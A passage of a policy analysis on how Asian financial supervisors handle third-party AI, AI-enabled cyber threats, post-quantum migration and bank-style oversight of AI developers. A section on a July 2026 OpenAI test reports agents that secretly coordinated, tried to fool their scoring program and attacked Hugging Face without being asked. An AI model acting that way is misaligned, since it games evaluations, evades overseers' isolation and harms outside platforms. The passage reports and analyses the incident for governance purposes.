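ASIFMA objected mainly to the scope of the third-party expectations. Most of the financial institutions it represents wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that they procure, not AI that suppliers use in their own operations or to deliver a service. They argued that nearly every supplier will soon use some AI, so the draft would cover a huge number of ordinary contracts.

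The objection is partly practical, because a bank cannot rate, validate or monitor a model that runs entirely inside a supplier's systems and that the bank neither chose nor configured. ASIFMA argued that suppliers should remain accountable for the parts they control, and that they could provide certificates or attestations of their own checks. It also pointed out that banks already assess suppliers by how much harm a failure of their service would do, whatever technology they use. A separate AI assessment of the same contract might add work without revealing much.

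The reply is that risk would move to wherever the guidelines did not apply. Suppose one bank buys a model to sort customers' complaints, and another pays a contractor to sort them with the same model. A mistake would harm customers equally at either bank. If the guidelines covered only the first bank, a bank could avoid them by hiring a contractor instead of buying the model, and the contractor might have weaker controls.

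ASIFMA is right that the same controls can't apply in both cases. The second bank can't validate the contractor's model, but it can send the contractor 200 old complaints and count how many come back sorted correctly. It can also require the contractor to keep records and to return the work to people if the error rate rises. These controls apply to the service, so they work whether a person or a model does the sorting.

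MAS's final wording allows for this. AI that a contractor uses to answer a bank's customers is clearly part of the services the bank delivers, while AI that a caterer uses to plan menus is not. There will be disputes over cases in between, such as a law firm that uses AI to draft a loan agreement its lawyers then rewrite. ASIFMA asked whether background tools such as copilots, which help a supplier's staff write or search, would count as introducing AI into a service. An inspector will probably care more about the answer if nobody reviews the copilot's work.

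### Concentration risk and correlated behaviour

A bank that manages its own suppliers well can still be exposed to risks it shares with other banks. Concentration risk is the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier. Correlated behaviour means that firms' systems make similar decisions at the same time, usually because they share a model or training data. This behaviour can do harm even when every supplier is working normally.

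Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse loans to 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an applicant who tries all three has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused by every one. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, the chance is 10%. Among 10,000 creditworthy applicants, the number refused by all three rises from ten to 1,000. Each bank's error rate is still 10%, so its validators would see no change.

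In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In an October 2025 follow-up, it found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring them. A 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti described concentration at several levels of AI supply, including chips, cloud computing and models. The largest technology companies operate at more than one of these levels, so a firm that switches models may still depend on the same underlying supplier.

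The best figures on financial firms come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in 2024 and found that third parties had implemented a third of their AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% of the data providers. These shares reflect how often firms named a supplier, so a chatbot for staff holidays could count as much as a fraud detector. The survey also found that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used, which they often attributed to third-party models.

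MAS could measure this risk across firms, because its March proposal would have each firm submit a register of its important third-party arrangements twice a year. However, firms would list material subcontractors only "where possible". If 12 banks use 12 software vendors and nine of those vendors use the same model, registers that stop at the vendor will show 12 separate suppliers. MAS could see the shared dependence if each entry also named the model developer.

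### What open-weight models solve

A bank can shorten the chain by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights for anyone to download. The bank can run the model on its own computers, keep the same version for as long as it likes, and continue using it if the developer goes out of business. For the payslip task, a small open-weight model may well be good enough.

The bank then takes over work the vendor and cloud provider used to do. It has to secure the system, install filters, fix faults and decide when the model is too old. According to CNPLaw, MAS's draft also expected firms to check the provenance and training data of open-source models. A bank can confirm that it downloaded the genuine file, but it can't check training data that the developer never released. In Hong Kong, a broker that fine-tunes such a model also takes on the SFC's requirements for developers.

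Running separate copies of the same model protects banks from a shared outage but does not make their decisions more varied, because ten banks using the same weights will tend to misread the same payslips. A correction may also spread more slowly than with a rented model, since each bank has to install it.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Britain and the European Union have given financial authorities some direct power over the most important suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make rules for the services the company provides to financial firms, demand information from it, investigate it, give it directions and restrict it from supplying those firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but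 a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company.

The EU has moved faster. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, the three European financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A lead overseer can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can ultimately make banks suspend or end their use of a supplier that ignores them.

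Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running and secure. An overseer could ask Microsoft how quickly it can restore a data centre that hosts a language model, but would have a weaker basis for asking why the model misreads weekly wages, because that concerns the quality of the output.

No financial supervisor in Singapore, Hong Kong, India or Thailand appears to have a comparable power to designate an AI developer. Japan comes closer than most, since its banking law lets the Financial Services Agency inspect a bank's contractors and demand reports from them, although a contractor may refuse for a legitimate reason. That power applies only to companies doing work for the bank, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a model developer two contracts away. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to allow oversight of major cloud and data centre companies, but it assigned that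 role to the national cyber agency and limited it to cybersecurity.

MAS influences suppliers mainly through their customers. Under the March proposal, a supplier should give MAS full and timely information when something goes seriously wrong. If it does not cooperate, MAS could in egregious cases ask firms to end or not renew their contracts with it. A large model developer would worry about this much less than a small software vendor whose only customers are banks in Singapore. If most banks relied on the large developer's model, asking them all to leave at the same time would cause some of the disruption MAS wanted to prevent.

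## Frontier models as a threat to the financial system

A bank could avoid most of the risks of third-party AI by not using AI, but it would still be exposed to criminals who use AI. Asian supervisors devoted much of their attention to this danger from April 2026, after Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a frontier model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

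A bank can test, restrict and switch off its own AI but not an attacker's, and it may never learn that an attacker used AI. The bank can only strengthen its own systems and press its suppliers to do the same. MAS's guidelines of October 2026 apply to the AI a firm uses, so they offer little help against attackers' AI.

### Less time to repair

All large programs contain flaws that could let an outsider do something the designers did not intend. When a program's maker learns of a flaw, it issues a correction, called a patch, which each bank then tests and installs. Criminals also learn of the flaw from the patch, and they can attack any bank that has not yet installed it.

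Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a patch, and criminals need 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The bank finishes with 15 days to spare. If an AI model cuts the criminals' time to five days, the bank is exposed for 25 days. Even if it patched within a week, it would be exposed for two days. *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, warns that usual patching timetables may become less effective for this reason. Patching does not help against a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers find before the software's maker knows about it.

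Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) warned that models could find so many flaws that software makers would issue a large number of patches within a short period. If a bank handles 20 important patches a month and each takes three days' work, it needs about three employees. With 100 patches, it would need 15. A bank without enough staff has to test less or install later, and an untested patch can bring down its systems. In Singapore, a bank that caused an outage this way could face a capital penalty like the one MAS imposed on DBS.

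Banks can also use these models to search their own programs and repair flaws before criminals find them. However, much of a bank's software belongs to suppliers, and the bank has to wait for them to patch it.

### How supervisors responded

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Japan's finance minister meets the central bank, the three largest banks and the stock exchange |
| 27 April | RBI issues an advisory to commercial banks |
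| Early May | MAS meets the chief executives of major financial institutions |
| 14 May | A Japanese working group of 36 organisations holds its first meeting |
| 22 May | Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank ask firms to take short-term measures |
| 1 June | RBI issues a similar advisory to payment system operators |
| 2 June | HKMA and SFC issue circulars |
| 28 July | MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announce a taskforce |

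Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for financial services, called the danger "a threat that is already upon us" after the April meeting, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She argued that finance is more exposed than other industries because its systems are closely connected and process payments in real time. An attack on one firm could therefore quickly disturb markets or make people doubt other firms' credit. The agency's newsletter, *アクセスFSA* (2026), published her remarks.

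In May the agency asked firms to check urgently whether they could keep track of their systems, patch and monitor them, and recover from an attack. It wanted top managers to lead this work themselves and give it enough staff and money. It also cited a UK AI Security Institute finding that frontier AI could not yet be said to succeed against well-defended systems, and concluded that firms should carry out the basic measures in its existing guidelines faster and more reliably. That was sensible advice, but the finding concerned an early version of Mythos. Anthropic has since released newer versions, so banks should not take much comfort from the finding now.

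**India.** According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), the RBI's advisories have two parts. The first covers defending against attackers. The RBI wants banks to assume that someone will eventually break in, to keep an up-to-date list of their software and its components, and to patch critical systems faster. If a bank leaves a flaw unrepaired, someone has to approve the exception and track it. Banks should also run drills on fraud by AI-generated voices and video.

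In the second part, on the banks' own AI, the RBI wants much the same risk ratings, named owners, inventories and third-party checks as MAS. It also says banks should treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, limit what it can reach and log everything it does. The RBI thus set out fairly full expectations for AI governance in a document about cyberattacks, more than seven months before its final guidance on models. Advisories are weaker than binding directions, but the RBI's Department of Supervision issued these, so inspectors will probably ask about them.

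### Singapore's taskforce

The Association of Banks in Singapore was already sharing intelligence among its members in April, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). MAS convened the banks' chief executives in early May. Oh (2026) reported in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* that boards were to take responsibility for the risk and not leave it to their technology teams. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency separately urged the owners of critical systems in all sectors to commission a review at board level.

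Board involvement matters because a technology team can install a patch, but it usually cannot decide to close the mobile app for a night to do so, or to replace a 20-year-old payment system that nobody can patch safely. Those decisions cost money and annoy customers, so someone senior has to make them.

MAS and ABS (2026) announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce on 28 July, though it had been meeting since May. Its members are MAS, ABS, the three local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange, the payment network NETS and Banking Computer Services. They will share experience of using AI in cyber defence, try out advanced AI tools, and write guidance on new controls for financial institutions.

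The taskforce's membership makes sense for protecting the country's payments, since a failure at any of these firms would affect millions of people. But it includes no foreign bank, insurer or AI developer. Some American banks with offices in Singapore may know more about Mythos than any member does, and the taskforce will have to get that knowledge through the association or outside experts.

The July announcement contained plans but no results. The guidance could be the most important plan because, if MAS adopts it, inspectors will have something definite to check, while trials of AI tools mainly benefit the firms that take part.

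### Hong Kong's circulars and breach test

The HKMA's circular *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) is dated 2 June, although its file number suggests 29 May. The HKMA expects banks to reassess their defences on the assumption that attacks will become faster and larger. It also expects them to assess their suppliers, because criminals increasingly attack banks through their suppliers. The circular sets no deadline for patches and relies mostly on existing requirements.

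The SFC issued its own circular to brokers and fund managers the same day. It had first discussed the threat with licensed firms and the main providers of internet trading platforms, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Davis Polk also cites a 27% rise in cybersecurity incidents over the year. Talking to the platform providers was a good idea because many small brokers rent their trading systems and cannot repair them.

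The HKMA wrote that breaches "will become more probable", and much of its circular is about how banks respond to them. The HKMA has long recommended that banks keep a third, separately protected copy of their data, in case attackers destroy both the live records and the ordinary backup. Banks that decided against this copy should now reconsider.

The HKMA is also developing a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework with the Hong Kong Association of Banks to test whether banks can recover from a breach. It aimed to hold a first run with selected banks in late 2026. Mythos made the test more urgent but probably did not prompt it, because the HKMA had already listed the framework and a pilot run in *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025.

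A hypothetical case shows what such a test could reveal. A bank makes its third copy every midnight, and attackers destroy its other records at 6 p.m., so the copy lacks the last 18 hours of transactions. If the bank handles two million transactions a day, spread evenly, its staff have to rebuild 1.5 million of them from the records of card networks and other banks. If it has 60 terabytes of data and can restore two an hour, customers will wait at least 30 hours to see their balances.

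The bank could work out these figures on paper, but a real exercise may show that only two employees know how to open the protected copy, or that the supplier has promised the same engineers to five banks. The HKMA expects banks to make sure suppliers have enough staff to help in a recovery, and the best check would be to test several banks at once.

The HKMA also set up a task force of financial authorities, firms, government departments and cyber experts. On 25 September, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, said the task force would publish results in the coming months, according to 观点新媒体's *港人工智能生成网络风险专责小组未来数月将发布成果* (2026).

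### Who got early access

A bank that can use a new model before criminals have anything similar has more time to fix its security flaws. Anthropic limited access to Mythos at first. DigitalToday reported in April that Anthropic had organised a defensive effort called Project Glasswing with companies such as Microsoft and Apple. JPMorgan and other large banks outside Asia had reportedly begun private tests.

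In April, Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters that India's National Payments Corporation, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, had sought early access to Mythos together with a few banks, but a source thought they might not get it. By then the RBI had consulted the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England about the model and was considering approaching Anthropic directly. By early June, Anthropic had extended Mythos to more than 15 further countries, including India. Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI* reported that an RBI deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the central bank would decide how to use the opportunity once it opened up. Details of who was taking part were not yet available.

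Japan's supervisor worked more closely with the developers. Its working group included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, the central bank, and firms ranging from the largest banks to internet banks, according to Okasaka, also reporting for Reuters. MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Anthropic Japan took part in the launch. It is plausible but not established that Japanese banks could use the model, because the two sources for this are weak. PulseAugur's *Japan FSA launches AI, cyber working group with major banks*, a machine-written summary, describes the three largest banks as acquiring access, and a company blog by Unimon mentions access rights.

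There is no good public evidence that supervisors or local banks in Singapore or Hong Kong had early access. The HKMA did cite "information asymmetry" from rapid developments across jurisdictions as a reason for its task force. It may have worried that American banks and authorities would learn about new flaws well before anyone in Hong Kong.

Meeting a developer is useful, but it does not replace using the model. Anthropic can tell a supervisor what its model found in widely used software, but it cannot know what the model would find in a Japanese bank's own programs unless somebody runs it on them. Developers also sell the tools that banks might buy for defence, so they have a commercial interest in how seriously supervisors take the threat.

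### Post-quantum cryptography

Banks protect payments and customer data with encryption that ordinary computers would take impractically long to break. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break some of it in hours. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable methods with ones designed to resist quantum computers.

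Banks cannot safely wait to upgrade their encryption until machines that can break it exist, because criminals can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose criminals copy loan files in 2029 that should stay secret for ten years, and someone breaks the encryption in 2033. The files become readable six years too early, even if the bank upgraded its encryption in 2030, because the upgrade does not protect copies that criminals already hold.

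Asian supervisors had started on this before the autumn:

- **Taiwan.** The Financial Supervisory Commission published a migration guide on 18 June and expects the industry to finish replacing the old methods by 2035, according to 鉅亨網's *迎戰量子破密危機！金管會發布金融業遷移指引 2035年前底層全面替換* (2026).
- **Hong Kong.** In July the HKMA (2026) gave its banks 2.3 out of 10 on a new index of preparedness. It wants them fully prepared by 2030, as Ye (2026), in *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats*, reported. In November it released a toolkit for banks with a local university.
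- **Singapore.** MAS promised supervisory expectations on the subject in July, and later proposed a circular with milestones and completion dates in MAS's *Consultation Paper on Quantum-Safe Migration Guidance and Timelines for the Financial Sector* (2026).

These timetables came under pressure at the end of November. CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had disclosed that AI companies had told it of advances that might make existing encryption breakable sooner than expected, and that the agency had called for an immediate move to post-quantum systems. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) reported that the Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to make the change as soon as possible. British guidance gives critical systems until 2031, but the central bank wants the most important banks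 to move faster. HSBC, Hong Kong's largest bank, reportedly told all its technology staff to work on cyber defence for the rest of the year.

As of 5 December, no Asian financial supervisor appears to have publicly brought its dates forward. Only a few days had passed, and the experts quoted in The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026) advised firms to speed up their upgrades without panicking. Even so, Taiwan's date of 2035 now looks late. MAS is in a better position if its circular is still a draft, since it can change the milestones before banks plan around them.

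### AI regulation or cybersecurity

Most of these measures regulate banks' defences and would make sense even if every attacker were human. A bank that uses no AI still has to patch faster, protect a copy of its data and practise recovering it. The RBI's advisories are the main exception, because 13 of their 19 groups of controls concern the AI that banks use. Those controls do not restrict the attackers' models, and the HKMA, the SFC and Japan's Financial Services Agency placed no conditions on how anyone trains, tests or releases a frontier model.

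The supervisors could act within weeks because they already had powers over banks' cybersecurity, and their demands do not depend on which model an attacker uses. A protected backup is also useful against older threats, such as a disgruntled employee. But banks bear the whole cost of defending against each improvement in attackers' models, including small banks that can barely afford it.

Supervisors learned about frontier models mostly secondhand. The HKMA based its warning on what "several A.I. firms and research institutes" had reported, Japan's agency relied on a British evaluation, and the RBI consulted foreign central banks. This is a reasonable start, because few financial supervisors employ people who could evaluate a frontier model. But AI developers and a British institute have no particular reason to test models against the payment software that Asian banks use.

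Singapore's planned trials could fill some of this gap if the taskforce runs AI tools on its members' own systems and MAS sees the detailed results. MAS would then know how many serious flaws the tools reported, how many of those were false alarms and how long the banks took to repair the rest. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, has argued that the new threats need global co-operation (Lai, 2026, *Regulators must think bigger to tackle tech risks, says Hong Kong SFC*). Sharing such results between supervisors would be a practical start, though banks will resist unless they trust every recipient to keep their unrepaired flaws secret.

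## What financial supervision can and cannot do about frontier AI

Asian supervisors have so far dealt with frontier AI through the banks that use it or must defend against it, not through the companies that build it. How much this matters depends on where the dangers of frontier AI arise and who can stop them.

The case for governing frontier AI through financial supervision rests on four premises:

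1. Serious harms appear when somebody deploys AI, not while a developer is building it.
2. In finance, licensed firms decide how to deploy it.
3. These firms can pass their supervisors' demands on to AI developers through contracts.
4. Supervisors can see when something goes wrong and have it corrected.

If all four are true, a country with a strong financial supervisor already governs much of what matters about AI in finance, without a new law or agency. No supervisor appears to have made the argument in this form, but guidance such as MAS's relies on most of it.

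### Harm before deployment

Most harms that bank inspectors worry about appear at deployment. A language model that confuses weekly and monthly wages hurts nobody until a bank uses it to assess loan applications, and even then the bank can prevent the harm by checking the figures.

Some dangers arise while a developer is training or testing a model, and a bank's controls would do nothing to stop agents from leaving the laboratory at that stage. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a testing environment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July. He worried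 that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and other experts may think it too gloomy.

When a developer uses its own model internally, no licensed financial firm is involved. A defender of the sectoral route could save the claim about deployment by counting this use as deployment, but would then have to give up the claim that licensed firms control it. Anthropic already treats internal use somewhat like deployment, waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

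Wrong refusals and misleading chatbots have probably affected far more people so far than AI agents escaping from tests. That is a good reason to keep supervising banks, but it doesn't make bank supervision a safeguard against the rarer and possibly much larger dangers.

### Uses that no licensed firm controls

A bank can decide whether a chatbot answers customers directly and how much an AI agent may pay. It does not control its customers' own agents, and it cannot influence how criminals use AI. A person needs no contract to download an openly available model. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, pointed out in October that malicious users can get around developers' safeguards by switching to such models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026).

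Criminals who use AI to steal or extort money usually need a bank to collect it. If a fraudster clones a manager's voice and asks for a transfer, the fraud fails when the bank holds the payment and calls the manager back. Supervisors can therefore make some misuse less profitable, even though they cannot prevent it. This works fairly well for payment fraud, less well for ransoms that victims pay in cryptocurrency through unlicensed exchanges, and not at all for someone who wants AI to help make a biological weapon.

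### How far a contract reaches

A developer will listen to banks partly because of what they spend. No reliable public figure appears to exist for the share of any leading developer's revenue that comes from financial firms. The nearest substitute is a 2024 forecast by the research firm IDC that financial services would account for more than a fifth of global AI spending through 2028. IDC's total includes hardware, consulting and many kinds of software, so finance's share of a model developer's revenue could be quite different.

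If finance supplied 20% of a developer's annual revenue of $50 billion, and financial firms in Singapore accounted for 2% of that share, they would pay the developer $200 million a year, or 0.4% of its revenue. To keep that business, the developer would probably agree to store data in Singapore, keep logs for longer or give more notice before it retires a version. It would not delay training its next model by three months if the delay would cost it billions.

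Supervisors would have more influence if they acted together, since those in the largest financial centres could account for most of the 20%. Banks are also valuable as references, because a hospital may trust a model more once several large banks have approved it. Features that developers build for banks, such as better logs, often become available to their other customers.

A contract covers only what the customer has reason to ask about. A bank that buys an AI tool to read payslips can ask for test results on payslips, but neither the bank nor the developer has an obvious reason to discuss how securely the developer runs an unrelated experiment on hacking.

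### What supervisors can see and correct

Supervisors are well placed to notice a fault that many banks share. Suppose an update makes a model get one extra answer in 10,000 wrong, always in the same way. A bank that receives 20,000 answers a month will see about two of these mistakes and will probably ignore them. If 30 banks of that size report their errors, the supervisor will have about 60 a month and can spot the pattern. The developer may have missed the fault because it does not see which answers the banks later corrected. This depends on banks reporting small errors, and the RBI's final guidance does not include the scheme for collecting AI incidents that the Indian committee proposed.

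Correcting the fault is harder, because MAS could tell all 30 banks to stop using the model but could not order the developer to repair it.

A supervisor may also look less hard for faults in a technology that it promotes, as MAS promotes AI. Tan reported that respondents to MAS's consultation on its AI guidelines expressed "strong support" for its approach, which may mean that the guidelines are sensible or that firms don't expect them to be a burden. Since firms also have up to two years to prepare, a critic could reasonably conclude that MAS has asked for what the industry was willing to give.

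The reply is that MAS was also promoting Singapore as a banking centre when it raised the capital requirement of the country's largest bank, so promoting the industry does not stop it from supervising strictly. American aviation is a less reassuring example. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe, and Congress changed that mandate only in 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida.

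### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

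Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had asked them to, and some joined in even though they recognised it was not part of their task.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Did it apply to OpenAI's test? |
|---|---|---|
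| MAS's AI guidelines | Financial institutions that use AI | No. OpenAI was not providing a financial service, and MAS issued the guidelines three months later |
| HKMA and SFC circulars and RBI advisories on AI-driven cyberattacks | The firms that each authority supervises | No, although a bank that used files from Hugging Face had good reason to check them |
| EU oversight of critical technology suppliers | 19 designated companies | No. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was on the list |
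| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most capable models | Yes, although it may not have required a report |

No financial guideline in Asia covered the test, and MAS's would not have done so even if they had been in force. California's SB 53, which had applied since January, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally, and to report critical safety incidents. Most of its definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. One definition covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' conduct met that definition.

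If a bank in Singapore had run the same test, MAS could have sent in inspectors, demanded the records, ordered the bank to stop and raised its capital requirement. It could have done so without its AI guidelines, because banks already have binding duties on technology risk. MAS has this leverage because it controls the bank's licence, and OpenAI has no equivalent licence.

The investigation also differed from a bank inspection. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting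 decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A bank examiner has a legal right to enter, and so has less reason to worry about losing access.

The investigators did better than most financial supervisors in one respect, publishing a detailed account within about six weeks. They also knew what to look for. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders conducting a thorough investigation to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Bank examiners already have a legal right to most of the equivalent access at a bank, but few would know how to use it at an AI laboratory.

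### Copying the methods of bank supervision

Governments could create a new authority to supervise AI developers using the methods of bank supervision, without involving financial supervisors. This proposal is separate from using MAS or the RBI to govern AI, so the weaknesses of the contract route do not count against it.

In September, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, citing banking as a precedent. In November, he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), most of which have a close equivalent in bank supervision.

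| Bank supervision | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|
| Banks assess their own risks, and supervisors review the assessments | Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Supervisors carry out inspections | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
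| Examiners work inside some of the largest banks | Evaluators get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices |
| Supervisors can refuse new activities or limit a bank's growth | Government can block a release, training run or internal use, and the law limits how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the industry advances |
| Supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement | No equivalent |

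Financial supervisors sometimes impose something similar to a limit on speed. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the American bank Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance, and kept the limit in place for seven years. The main difference is that the Federal Reserve acted against one bank after a scandal, whereas Amodei wants to slow a whole industry before a disaster.

Experience in banking also shows the risks of placing evaluators inside a firm. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, when the London Whale was building up his positions, and they did not recognise the danger in time. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and described examiners who deferred too much to the banks they examined. Evaluators at an AI laboratory may be more tempted to defer,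 because the company could be their next employer. Rotating them every year or two would help, but they would leave just as they were coming to understand the systems.

Embedded evaluators have already started work at Anthropic, but the arrangement is voluntary, so the company could in principle end it. Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. According to Stanton, Amodei warned that one company could endanger the public even if most others behaved safely.

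Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic was narrower than bank supervision, partly because developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Payment alone does not necessarily undermine supervision, since banks' fees fund the OCC, a US bank regulator, but a bank cannot choose its examiner. If a developer can choose among registered evaluators, they may compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities chose and paid them.

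The draft also set a high threshold for intervention. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Basel criteria let a supervisor act once it judges that a bank is engaging, or is likely to engage, in unsafe practices. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and, by Amodei's account, did minimal economic damage. A bank supervisor who saw such poor control over a test would probably intervene immediately, but a regulator acting under the draft might have had to wait for something worse. Amodei's November principles appear broader because they would let the government block an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

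Amodei's company would have to follow these rules, which makes his support for them more credible. It could also gain from them, since large developers can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated company more than the public.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

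A supervisor can make a bank hold slightly more capital when its risk is slightly greater, as MAS did when it raised the multiplier for DBS from 1.5 to 1.8. AI has no agreed unit of risk that would let a regulator do the same. Requiring a developer to hold $5 billion would help compensate people after a moderate accident, but it would do little about a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth. Without a unit of risk, a regulator has to choose mainly among warnings, fines and bans. It may hesitate to ban a product that millions of people use, so a developer may expect nothing worse than a fine it can afford.

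**Loss history.** Banks have centuries of defaults to learn from, and a trading model can be tested against the market every day. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. If developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each had carried the same independent risk, that record would still be compatible with a risk of nearly 6% per model. Even this calculation overstates the record's value, because the next model will have abilities that the first 50 lacked. Regulators therefore have to rely more on near misses such as the July break-in, which is a strong reason to make developers report them.

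A new authority would need inspectors who understand how developers train and test models, and it would have to compete with those developers to hire them. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". At OpenAI, the outside investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable. An authority could hire more people, but it would probably still need AI to read the records of other AI, and it would have to validate those tools too.

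Some practices transfer more easily. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett's 2023 paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence that banks use. This requires neither a capital measure nor a long record of losses. A laboratory could also keep an inventory of its experiments and name a senior manager responsible for each dangerous one. Before such an experiment began, someone independent of the team could ask whether the agents could communicate with each other.

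### Sectoral, general or combined regulation

The British government argued for the sectoral approach in a 2023 white paper. It proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, at first without a new law. The reasoning is that the same model needs different controls when it is used to refuse loans than when it is used to draft emails, and that a financial supervisor understands lending better than a new AI agency would.

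*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued in the same year that governments also need rules for developers, because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and it is hard to prevent misuse of a deployed model or to stop its abilities from spreading. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. A regulator of banks, hospitals or airlines would see these dangers too late.

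General rules for developers also save work. If ten sector regulators each have 50 firms question the same developer, it receives 500 questionnaires about one model and may send every firm the same promotional material. A single regulator with the right to inspect the developer could learn more from one visit.

American states have moved first on such rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state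 laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that Congress passes.

In the EU, the AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, while financial supervisors usually inspect the credit models that banks use. This division is sensible because each authority deals with companies and problems it can understand, but it works only if the authorities share information. A bank supervisor who sees the same fault at 30 banks should tell the AI Office, and the AI Office should warn bank supervisors when a developer reports a serious incident.

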